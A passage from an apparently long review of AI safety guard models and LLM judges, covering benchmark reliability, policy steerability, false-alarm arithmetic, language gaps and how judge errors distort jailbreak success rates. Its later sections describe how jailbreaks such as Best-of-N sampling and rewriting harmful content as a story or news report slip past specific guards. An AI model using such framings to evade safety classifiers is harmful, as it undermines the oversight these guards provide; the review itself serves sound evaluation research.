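These scores are too low for ordinary inaccuracy to explain. A program that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 61% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 75.8. That is higher than the scores of all seven rivals and Qwen3Guard's 72.3 in loose mode. With an F1 of 5.7, NemoGuard can have caught no more than 41 of the 862 harmful prompts, however many false alarms it raised. WildGuard scores 82.0 on a Chinese translation of its own test set and 17.8 here, so Chinese isn't the main obstacle.

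One explanation is that the rival guards have no rule against this content. Google trained ShieldGemma to detect sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. If a prompt spreads a false story about a government but contains none of these, "safe" is the right answer under ShieldGemma's rules. The other explanation is that the rivals lack the ability to recognize this content. Distinguishing a demonstrable falsehood about a historical event from an unwelcome opinion requires knowledge of the event, and Qwen3Guard may have gained more of that knowledge from its training data, which is more than a quarter Chinese.

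Most of the gap probably reflects agreement with the developer's own rules. The Qwen team wrote the rule, built the test and trained the guard on labels meant to follow the rule, so the score of 88.6 shows mainly that the training worked. The score is useful to a company that wants to enforce this rule, but it is weak evidence that Qwen3Guard would recognise political misinformation as, say, a European election regulator would define it. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the labels in an in-house test set keep to the written rule, which covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods, or extend to other political speech. One way to check would be to have people outside Alibaba label the same examples using the written rule, then compare their labels with the team's.

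The political set also has a large effect on the Chinese prompt average, which covers only three sets. With it, the largest Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 85.1 to 68.4. Without it, Qwen3Guard leads by only 83.4 to 78.5 when the better mode is used for each set, and in strict mode it scores 78.0, slightly behind PolyGuard. On Chinese responses, Qwen3Guard keeps a larger lead without the political set, scoring 84.3 in strict mode against 76.1 for WildGuard.

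### Giving a guard different rules

Strict and loose mode shift the boundary between safe and unsafe for all nine categories at once. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents this as too coarse and lets the developer choose, for each request, which categories to check and a sensitivity between 0 and 1. Developers can already do part of this with Qwen3Guard. Its verdict includes a category, so a few lines of code could treat Controversial as unsafe for self-harm and safe for politics. Neither approach lets developers change what a category means, so neither can apply the forum's rule about cheating.

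gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this limit because it reads the developer's own rules at run time, an approach that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, calls "bring-your-own-policy". The forum's owner could write down what counts as cheating, test the wording on some old posts, and revise it the next day without retraining anything.

OpenAI tested this ability by giving the guard several safety policies at once and counting a text as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger guard labelled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. The open gpt-oss models from which OpenAI trained both guards scored about 32%, so the extra training helped a good deal. Because one wrong label fails the whole text, a guard that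 judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

OpenAI reports an F1 of 82.9 on its own moderation set for both sizes of its guard, with the company's internal safety policies in the prompt. As with Qwen's political set, the same company wrote the rules, released the test set and trained the guard. Manohararajah and Thangarasa gave the smaller guard their own safety policy instead, and it scored 78.5 on OpenAI's set. On ToxicChat it scored 74.0, compared with the 79.9 OpenAI found using a short set of rules adapted from its own. Other differences in the set-up may explain part of these gaps. Still, a guard that follows the rules in its prompt should agree less with the old labels when those rules change, so the lower scores are partly a sign that the method works.

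### Whether models follow the rules they read

Alloula and colleagues, at Oxford and the AI company Cohere, tested this directly on 13 models. Ten were LLM judges, and three were guards: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They separated two abilities that a single accuracy figure mixes together. Write f(x | s) for a model's verdict on prompt x under safety policy s. Then

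context-sensitivity = the share of prompts for which f(x + c | s) ≠ f(x | s)

steerability = the share of prompts for which f(x | s′) ≠ f(x | s)

Here c is an explanation of something in the prompt, such as a note that "alky" is slang for alcohol, and s′ is a changed safety policy. The explanation may help the model find the correct label but never changes that label. The changed policy alters the correct label for some prompts.

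They used three main datasets. The first has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. The second has 194 English prompts built around slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the models would not have been trained on. The third is a sample of 1,000 requests and responses from SORRY-Bench, a public test of whether models comply with unsafe requests. For the first two datasets, professional annotators recorded a verdict and the type and severity of any harmful content, so the researchers could work out the correct label under a new safety policy without having everything annotated again.

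Explanations raised the average F1 by about 6 points on the prompts with recent slang and events, but they brought no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because most of the models had already learned the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on either set of prompts.

Changing the rules had much less effect than it should have. One altered safety policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a listed harm unsafe, even in neutral information, so "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" was a violation. On the multilingual prompts, the models changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when more than 15% should have changed, so they made at most about a third of the required changes.

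Their accuracy fell accordingly. Alloula and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe items and the share of safe items that a model labels correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. On the multilingual prompts, balanced accuracy was 67.2% under the original rules, 57.5% when the rules on self-harm and sexual content changed, and 54.1% when every mention became unsafe. Removing the safety policy from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy under the original rules. The models had evidently learned similar rules in training, so a test that uses conventional rules can't show whether a model has followed the policy in its prompt.

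The researchers then asked the models to sort the same prompts by the same criteria into categories 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, and steerability more than doubled. This suggests that the models could follow the altered rules, but that the word "unsafe" had made them revert to the definition they had learned.

Steerability includes every changed verdict, whether or not the change is correct. With neutral labels, accuracy under the altered rules rose in eight of the ten comparisons that Alloula and colleagues report, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. It fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing, when the models judged multilingual responses under the rule against any mention. The neutral instruction also stated each category's criteria more directly, which may have helped the models follow them. But clearer wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two instructions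 gave similar accuracy under the original rules.

The researchers ran a cleaner test with an absurd rule that made only mentions of ball sports unsafe. Most models scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other harmless subjects, but Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard did significantly worse. On harmful prompts, which count as safe under this rule, Nemotron, the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya each got more than 15% wrong. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is trained to read its rules, was not among the models that struggled.

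Some of this resistance to new rules may be deliberate. A guard that drops its rules whenever the prompt contains new ones is easier to misuse, and a developer who never intends to change the rules may prefer one that keeps them. Ordinary test scores don't reliably show which guards will follow new rules, because Alloula and colleagues found no reliable correlation between steerability and accuracy. Among the LLM judges, GPT-5.2 was consistently one of the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least.

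Models' verdicts may also change when the rules are reworded but their meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four LLM judges of AI agents' behaviour and found that cosmetic rewording of the rules affected their verdicts about as strongly as real changes did. Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of their models kept the same accuracy under three rewordings of the instruction. Both findings can hold, because accuracy stays level when as many verdicts become wrong as become right, though each changed verdict still matters to the person whose post is blocked.

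### Rulebooks with exceptions

Real safety policies are longer than the ones in these experiments, and their rules interact. Zhang and colleagues built 1,000 conversations and paired each with three safety policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. The hardest has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't fall back on familiar ideas of harm. The model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually about six. The table shows how often it succeeded:

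| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The guard's score fell from 38.6% to 2.0% but recovered when it was given one rule at a time, which suggests that it can apply a rule but can't keep track of how thirty of them fit together. Working rule by rule takes a separate call for each rule. It also requires matching each rule with the relevant context, which the researchers had already done but a developer would have to do in practice. Other guards that accept custom rules did worse, even with independent rules given one at a time. FlexGuard got 26.7% of conversations exactly right,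 DynaGuard 6.5% and ShieldLM none.

A filter can block a message without the exact list of broken rules, so these figures understate how useful such a guard might be. Language models also wrote the conversations and voted on the labels. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, but a single wrong label makes a correct answer count as a failure.

Guards trained specifically for changing rules may do better. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.5% and an F1 of 77.9 for a 4-billion-parameter guard on several tests with custom safety policies. The guard does most of its reasoning in ten internal steps without writing them out, then gives a short verdict that lists the clauses broken. Li and colleagues found it about 11 times faster than a Qwen model of the same size that writes out its reasoning. Their tests differ from those of Zhang and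 colleagues, so the scores don't show how the guard would handle thirty rules with exceptions.

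## What benchmark scores say about accuracy in use

A guard's precision depends on the share of harmful items in the material it classifies, and that share is far higher in most test sets than in ordinary traffic. Suppose a guard flags 85% of harmful items (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows its results on a balanced test of 1,000 items and on 100,000 messages of which 1% are harmful.

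| | Balanced test | Traffic with 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 500 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 425 | 850 |
| Missed | 75 | 150 |
| Harmless items | 500 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | 25 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 425/450 = 94.4% | 850/5,800 = 14.7% |
| F1 | 89.5 | 25.0 |

The guard makes errors at the same rates in both columns. Its precision falls because the traffic contains so many more harmless messages to get wrong. In general,

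precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

where p is the harmful share of the material, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate. When 1% of traffic is harmful, this guard would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.9% for even half of its flags to be right.

A precision of 15% would be hard to accept in a filter that blocks whatever it flags, because the filter would block 4,950 harmless messages to stop 850 harmful ones. It may be fine for the first stage of a layered system, where a slower reviewer would read only the 5,800 flagged messages instead of all 100,000. The reviewer would not see the 150 harmful messages that the first stage missed.

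Some companies report much lower false-alarm rates in production. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Anthropic's report that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude traffic. At that rate, a guard with 85% recall would have a precision of about 94% even if only 1% of traffic were harmful. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrower range of harm than a general guard. An ordinary test set is also too small to confirm such a low rate. A guard that raised no false alarms on 500 harmless prompts might still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms in the traffic above.

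The same arithmetic makes F1 scores from different test sets hard to compare. With the same error rates, the guard in the table would have an F1 of 92 on a set of only harmful items, 89 on a balanced set and 74 on a set that was 10% harmful. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so false alarms are impossible there and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. An average over several test sets mixes different shares of harmful items, and the result doesn't correspond to any particular stream of traffic.

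When harm is rare, a few errors also change the score a lot. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports results for a small Russian and English guard from two versions of the testing software. Of the 945 Russian replies, 6.5% were harmful. The second version produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss. The false-alarm rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%, but precision fell from 68.9% to 56.8% and F1 from 75.6 to 67.1.

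A developer who knows a guard's recall and false-alarm rate can put an estimate of the harmful share of their own traffic into the formula. This works only if both rates are about the same on that traffic as on the test, and the false-alarm rate in particular varies a lot with the kind of harmless material.

### False alarms on prompts that sound harmful

Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured false alarms on PHTest and on the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a similar collection. Their company, Exstill, sells guards that compete with the others in the comparison. The last column gives the average F1 on English prompts. For guards with two modes, the average uses the better mode's score on each test set.

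| Guard | PHTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench hardest flagged | F1, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exstill's guard, 4 billion | 9.8% | 7.2% | 88.9 |
| Exstill's guard, 1.7 billion | 20.0% | 14.9% | 88.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 23.8% | 82.2% | 89.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 29.2% | 72.7% | 88.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 10.6% | 75.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.8% | 90.5% | 86.3 |

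The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest F1 in the table but also flags more than four fifths of the OR-Bench prompts. It can do both because the test sets behind the F1 average contain few prompts like those in OR-Bench. Llama Guard 4 raises few false alarms, but its low F1 suggests that this is partly because it flags less text overall, whether harmful or not.

These percentages are far higher than any guard's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic because the prompts were chosen to be difficult. But if one message in a hundred resembled the OR-Bench prompts, a guard that flagged 82% of them would raise about 820 false alarms per 100,000 messages from those prompts alone, nearly as many as the 850 harmful messages caught in the earlier example.

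The size of Exstill's lead is less certain. Manohararajah and Thangarasa don't say whether they counted a Controversial label as a flag, which could change Qwen3Guard's figures a good deal. They also wrote the safety policy they gave gpt-oss-safeguard, so its 90.5% may partly reflect their wording. The result for Llama Guard 4 is easier to believe because its predecessor also did well on PHTest in *Safety Reconstructed*, but an independent group would need to repeat the other results.

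### Scores by language

A guard's accuracy in English can be a poor predictor of its accuracy in other languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores by language for toxic prompts from RTP-LX and for responses from a multilingual set called PolyGuard. In the table, "major" is the average over the other languages that the Qwen team lists individually (nine for prompts and eight for responses), calculated from the team's figures. "Rest" is the team's own average over 30 further languages for prompts and eight for responses. The Qwen3Guard scores are for its strict mode.

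| Guard | Prompts: English / major / rest | Responses: English / major / rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 92.1 / 87.9 / 83.9 | 78.4 / 77.2 / 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 90.2 / 81.6 / 72.2 | 75.7 / 74.8 / 72.8 |
| PolyGuard's own guard | 91.2 / 87.2 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 72.7 / 74.9 |
| WildGuard | 93.9 / 59.9 / 37.5 | 74.5 / 66.8 / 58.8 |

WildGuard, trained on English, scores higher than the largest Qwen3Guard on English prompts, but its score falls by more than half in the less common languages. In Arabic, its F1 on prompts is 17.3. A company that chose between the two by their English scores would have picked a very poor guard for its Arabic users.

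A multilingual guard's average score can hide poor results in some languages. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 75.3 on Indonesian prompts, well below its average over the 30 less common languages. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, because Indonesian makes up 5.4% of the training set, more than Japanese, Arabic or French. PolyGuard's guard also drops to 74.6 on Indonesian prompts. The Indonesian part of the test may simply be harder, or its annotators may have used a different standard for what counts as unsafe.

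Qwen3Guard's scores on responses hardly vary between languages. That is encouraging, but the two tests were made differently. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, the PolyGuard set is a translation of WildGuard's English test set, while native speakers translated and adapted the prompts in RTP-LX. A guard that reads a language well can do well on translated English material without recognising local insults or dangers. A translated test probably also resembles the machine-translated examples that Qwen3Guard was trained on. RTP-LX, where the gaps between languages are larger, is likely to be the better guide to how well a guard detects local abuse.

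### Checks against human labels

Two groups that used guard models to grade their experiments had people check a sample of the guards' verdicts. These checks covered the refusal label and did not test whether the guards can recognise harm.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often small language models refused a large set of prompts, using WildGuard as the main judge and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as a second. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models without seeing the guards' verdicts, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Against these labels, WildGuard had an accuracy of 0.880 and Qwen3Guard 0.896. Chang and colleagues ran no statistical test on the difference and note that the uncertainty ranges overlap, so these results don't establish that Qwen3Guard is more accurate.

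These figures are weighted because the researchers deliberately filled 40% of the sample with responses on which the guards disagreed. The weights restore the original proportions. Without them, WildGuard's accuracy would be 0.758, so here too the score depends on the composition of the sample as well as on the guard.

When the guards disagreed, Qwen3Guard was right about 60% of the time and WildGuard about 40%. Together with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that they disagreed on only about 8% of responses, so Qwen3Guard's 20-point lead on those responses gives it an overall lead of about 1.6 points. When the guards agreed, they were right between 91% and 95% of the time.

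Before the audit, Chang and colleagues predicted that WildGuard would reach an accuracy of at least 90% and a kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard's accuracy was 88%, but its kappa was 0.517, well below the 0.766 that the two people reached with each other before their discussion. Accuracy can be high while kappa is much lower when one answer is much more common than the other, because a judge can then often be right by chance.

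WildGuard's errors were also mostly refusals that it labelled as non-refusals. In a second audit, of 400 responses by 150 small models to adversarial prompts, 30% were non-refusals according to human labels, and 55% according to WildGuard. WildGuard identified 97.7% of the true non-refusals (recall), but only 52.8% of the responses it labelled as non-refusals were correct (precision). Uncorrected, its figures would have made the models look almost twice as easy to break as they were. Chang and colleagues corrected their averages for this overcount. All the models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may write refusals that are easier to recognise.

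*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to detect refusals in Arabic. Two annotators labelled 300 responses without seeing the model's verdicts, and Qwen3Guard matched their final labels on 88.7% of them, with a 95% interval from 85.3% to 91.7%. Aya Expanse, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, matched on 91.0%. The difference was too small to be conclusive.

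Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 77.5% on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Part of the problem is that the task is hard for people too, since annotators agreed on only 75% of these responses before settling their differences. But Aya Expanse matched the final labels on 87.5%, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation. Zbib and colleagues no longer have the subgroup sizes, but their percentages fit a group of 40, where 31 correct would be Qwen3Guard's score and 35 would be Aya's. With a group that small, Qwen3Guard's true accuracy on Arabizi could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

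Qwen3Guard's errors made the tested models look better both at answering harmless prompts and at refusing harmful ones. On a balanced part of the audit, it found that the models had refused 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. An overall accuracy near 89% does not show that the errors favour the models.

The Arabic audit also shows why a guard's accuracy on refusals doesn't measure its accuracy on harm. Annotators didn't count 44 of the responses to harmful prompts as effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful or helped with the request, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. A guard could label every refusal correctly and still misjudge which of these 44 were harmful.

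### New prompts and old test sets

A guard may also score well on a public test because its training data contained the same items. Young (2025) suspected this after testing ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, a drop of 57.2 points. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, which is too small to explain the drop.

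The new prompts included 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones, whereas the public prompts included 800 harmful and at least 500 harmless ones. The public mix therefore favors a guard that usually passes harmless prompts. But this effect is limited, because Qwen3Guard's recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, also fell by about 48 points or more. It caught at least 84% of the harmful public prompts, even if all its errors there were misses, and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, even if it got all 10 harmless ones wrong.

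Young interprets the drop in accuracy as a sign of possible contamination, meaning that the training data overlapped with the test. The simpler explanation is that the new prompts were harder. He wrote them to test sophisticated attacks and expected guards to do worse on those than on openly harmful requests. All ten guards were less accurate on the new prompts, even though several companies had trained them on different data. Contamination could have affected all ten, since public prompts circulate widely, but harder prompts would have produced the same pattern without it.

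Differences in set-up could also account for some of the fall. In describing how his software read the verdicts, Young mentions Safe and Unsafe but not Controversial, the label one would expect Qwen3Guard to use for requests that are hard to classify. The Llama Guard models he tested caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts across the whole test, while Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught 96.1% of theirs. The prompts differ, but the gap is wide enough to make it worth checking whether each guard received its instructions in the form its developers intended.

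A guard's accuracy on new prompts is more useful than the size of its drop in score from public to new prompts, though Young recommends judging guards mainly by the drop. A guard that is wrong half the time on both kinds of prompt would have no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it was also one of two guards that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

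Outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts, because the Qwen team hasn't released its training data. Oblakov and colleagues checked their own guard's training data and found that it overlapped with at least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test, 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2% of ToxicChat. They disclosed the overlap next to the scores and rescored the guard to adjust for it. Their search compared texts only within one language, so it would have missed a test item whose translation was in the training data.

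In this case, the overlap seems to have had a limited effect on the guard's scores. The guard missed 4 of the 4,417 Russian attacks. Removing the overlapping 27.1% would leave about 3,220 attacks, and even if all four misses were among them, recall would be 99.9%. The remaining attacks could still closely resemble the training data, since the same team assembled both. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, where more than a fifth of the test overlapped, the guard scored 82, below most of the 15 guards in the comparison. An NVIDIA guard whose training data also overlapped with that test came first with 87, but four others without a reported overlap scored 86.

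Separating the effects of memorisation and prompt difficulty would take a more controlled test than Young's. One could reword the public prompts without changing their meaning, have people confirm that the new versions are no harder to judge, and see whether the guard's accuracy drops. A large drop would suggest that the guard had memorised the original wording. Oblakov and colleagues used a simpler safeguard that any developer could copy. Before development began, they set aside 156 requests and 156 responses for a final check, and they ran the guard on them only once, after training was finished.

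## Errors on unfamiliar models, attacks and writing styles

A guard's error rates are measured on particular texts and can be different on others. Suppose a company tests a guard on a chatbot that refuses in one short sentence. If the company's next chatbot refuses with a long explanation that repeats parts of the request, the guard might flag some of these refusals as harmful, even though the new chatbot is no less safe.

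This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the outputs a guard was trained or tested on and those it now has to classify. Distribution shift causes real errors on new material, unlike test-set contamination, which inflates a guard's scores on old material.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) separates three kinds of distribution shift. Model shift occurs when the responses come from a model with a different writing style. Attack shift occurs when a jailbreak distorts the response, for example into rambling or garbled text. Data shift occurs when the content is harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda instead of open violence. A safety evaluation can involve all three at once, because researchers often try several jailbreaks on several models across many kinds of harm.

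### A human audit of flagged responses

The study began with 100 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. The researchers put them to four open models: Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 32 billion. They made each request directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. One jailbreak, Best-of-N, samples up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Another uses a judge's scores to guide its search.

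The study tested four systems that it calls LLM judges, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are guard models. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 trained to recognise whether a response carries out a specified harmful behaviour, and JailJudge was designed to assess jailbreaks.

People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 of the responses themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The ratings measure whether the model was willing to help, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

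The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was not much better, and is given as 57% in one place in the study and 53% in another.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for the larger Gemma. The effect of an attack also varied by model, so a judge's accuracy on one model's jailbroken responses does not reliably predict its accuracy on another's.

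A different threshold would not have helped much. For responses from Llama 3.1, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while guessing would do so half the time. If a judge can't rank harmful responses above harmless ones, changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

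Some requests were much harder to judge than others. The researchers kept only the 41 on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70%, and released these as an easier benchmark. They used the same results to choose the requests and to calculate the new accuracy, so part of the improvement is probably luck. A benchmark of easily judged requests would also leave out subtle harms, which may most need checking.

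### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

Jailbreak researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack gets a harmful response. If an attack makes many attempts at each request, researchers commonly count one flagged response as a success, so a single false alarm can make a failed attack on that request count as successful.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is

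1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and each request gets 50 attempts, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests. With 10,000 attempts per request, even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce a false success on 63% of requests.

Real successes accumulate in the same way. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. A high success rate after many attempts may therefore reflect a real weakness, false alarms, or both.

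Nguyen and colleagues had an older chatbot, Llama 2, answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. Counting every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 100%. The rate was 50% when an LLM judge, Qwen3-30B, scored the responses using the rules from StrongREJECT, a test of how useful a response is to someone making a harmful request. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. No one labelled the responses by hand, so the true rate is unknown, but the measured rate depended heavily on how they were judged.

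To estimate the inflation, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, measured against human labels. In the case the paper highlights, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, one attack gets flagged responses to 90 of 100 requests, but the judge's precision is 20%, so the corrected rate is 18%. Another attack gets flagged responses to only 50 of 100 requests, but the precision is 60%, so its corrected rate is 30%.

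This correction is rough. It removes false alarms but does not add back harmful responses the guard missed, so it can only lower the rate. It also applies a precision measured on single responses to a rate that counts requests. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, but a request with five has a 71% chance and a request with ten has a 92% chance.

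The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. That should help, though probably less than expected from these figures, because a model may give much the same answer ten times, and a judge that is wrong about one version is likely to be wrong about the others.

### Why "coin flip" overstates the problem

The researchers first ran a trained version of StrongREJECT on every response and discarded those it scored as safe, so people labelled only the responses it had flagged. They did this because most jailbreak attempts produce obvious refusals, and paying people to label thousands of them would reveal little. As a result, the near-chance accuracy applies to a preselected set of difficult cases.

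Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that it labels correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, and the guard labels 55 of those correctly. The guard's accuracy is 55% on the flagged responses but 95.5% overall.

The selection also makes the judges look worse at ranking responses. StrongREJECT had already rated every response in the human-labelled set as harmful, so any signs of harm that the other judges share with it are less useful for separating these responses. Similarly, entrance-exam scores predict grades less well among admitted students than among all applicants, because everyone admitted had a fairly high score.

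The flagged responses still matter because they determine an attack's success rate. The study is good evidence that a flag from one judge is a weak sign of a successful jailbreak, particularly after many attempts. It is much weaker evidence about misses, because no person reviewed the harmful responses that StrongREJECT scored as safe. The study therefore doesn't show how many there were or whether the four judges would have flagged them.

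The study also seems to have two percentages swapped. The researchers describe the human-labelled set as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but their counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, or 22% harmful. The counts are probably right, since the researchers also note that there are fewer responses at higher harm ratings. On these figures, more than three quarters of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, though this may be partly because so few of the attempts succeeded.

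A test without this kind of preselection gave a much better result for one of the same judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set has 400 jailbreak responses from four models, including refusals, and the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on it. The other five evaluators all used a general-purpose model as the judge, and the one that applied StrongREJECT's scoring rules reached 89.5%.

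The second set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals. Only 73 (22%) are successful jailbreaks, about the same share as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. StrongREJECT's rules did even better here, at 93.0%. The weakest evaluator for which Mu quotes figures had an accuracy of 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Its accuracy was only about 7.5 percentage points higher than the 78% that labelling every response a failure would have given.

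Leaving out refusals evidently makes judging harder, but accuracy stays above chance. The two studies also used different models, attacks and labelling rules, so preselection may not explain the whole gap between their results.

### When errors hide successful attacks

Judges' errors can also make an attack look less successful than it was. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated evaluator with human labels on jailbreak attempts. The evaluator wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. The labellers were experts in testing models, not in biology or the other subjects, so some of the labels may be wrong.

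The panel of evaluators in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had the opposite bias. It missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, partly because its developers tuned it to keep misses low.

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that shows what such rates do to a measured result:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The table applies it to both evaluators, assuming that their error rates stay the same.

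| True share of harmful responses | Measured with MLCommons' panel | Measured with AI Security Leaderboard's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 47% | 17% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |

With MLCommons' panel, a model that gave harmful responses 5% of the time would appear to give them 40% of the time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore warns against treating its absolute rates as precise. It instead grades each system against a fixed reference, so that errors common to both largely cancel out. This works only if the panel's error rates are similar across systems, and model shift can make them differ.

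A guard may also overcount successful attacks because it was built for a different task. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of disguised jailbreaks, rejected WildGuard as a judge of whether attacks had worked. WildGuard flagged responses for harmful intent or wording even when they restated the topic without completing the harmful task. A filter might reasonably block some of those responses, but counting them as successful attacks inflates the attack success rate.

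The researchers instead used GPT-5 mini as an LLM judge. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged 5% of responses and missed 23%. The resulting success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, unless real successes were rare.

### The same content in a different style

Responses from different models or attacks differ in both content and style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed only the style. A language model rewrote each of 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the new versions. Their labels matched the originals for at least 99% of the responses in every style, so the rewriting had hardly changed which responses were harmful.

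All four systems in this test were guards or specialised classifiers. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each one missed:

| Guard or classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

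Telling the content as a story tripled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate and raised ShieldGemma's by 20 percentage points. WildGuard's rose by 10 points, though the study's text gives the increase as 12. Llama Guard 3's miss rate did not rise, but its false-alarm rate went from 12% to 18%.

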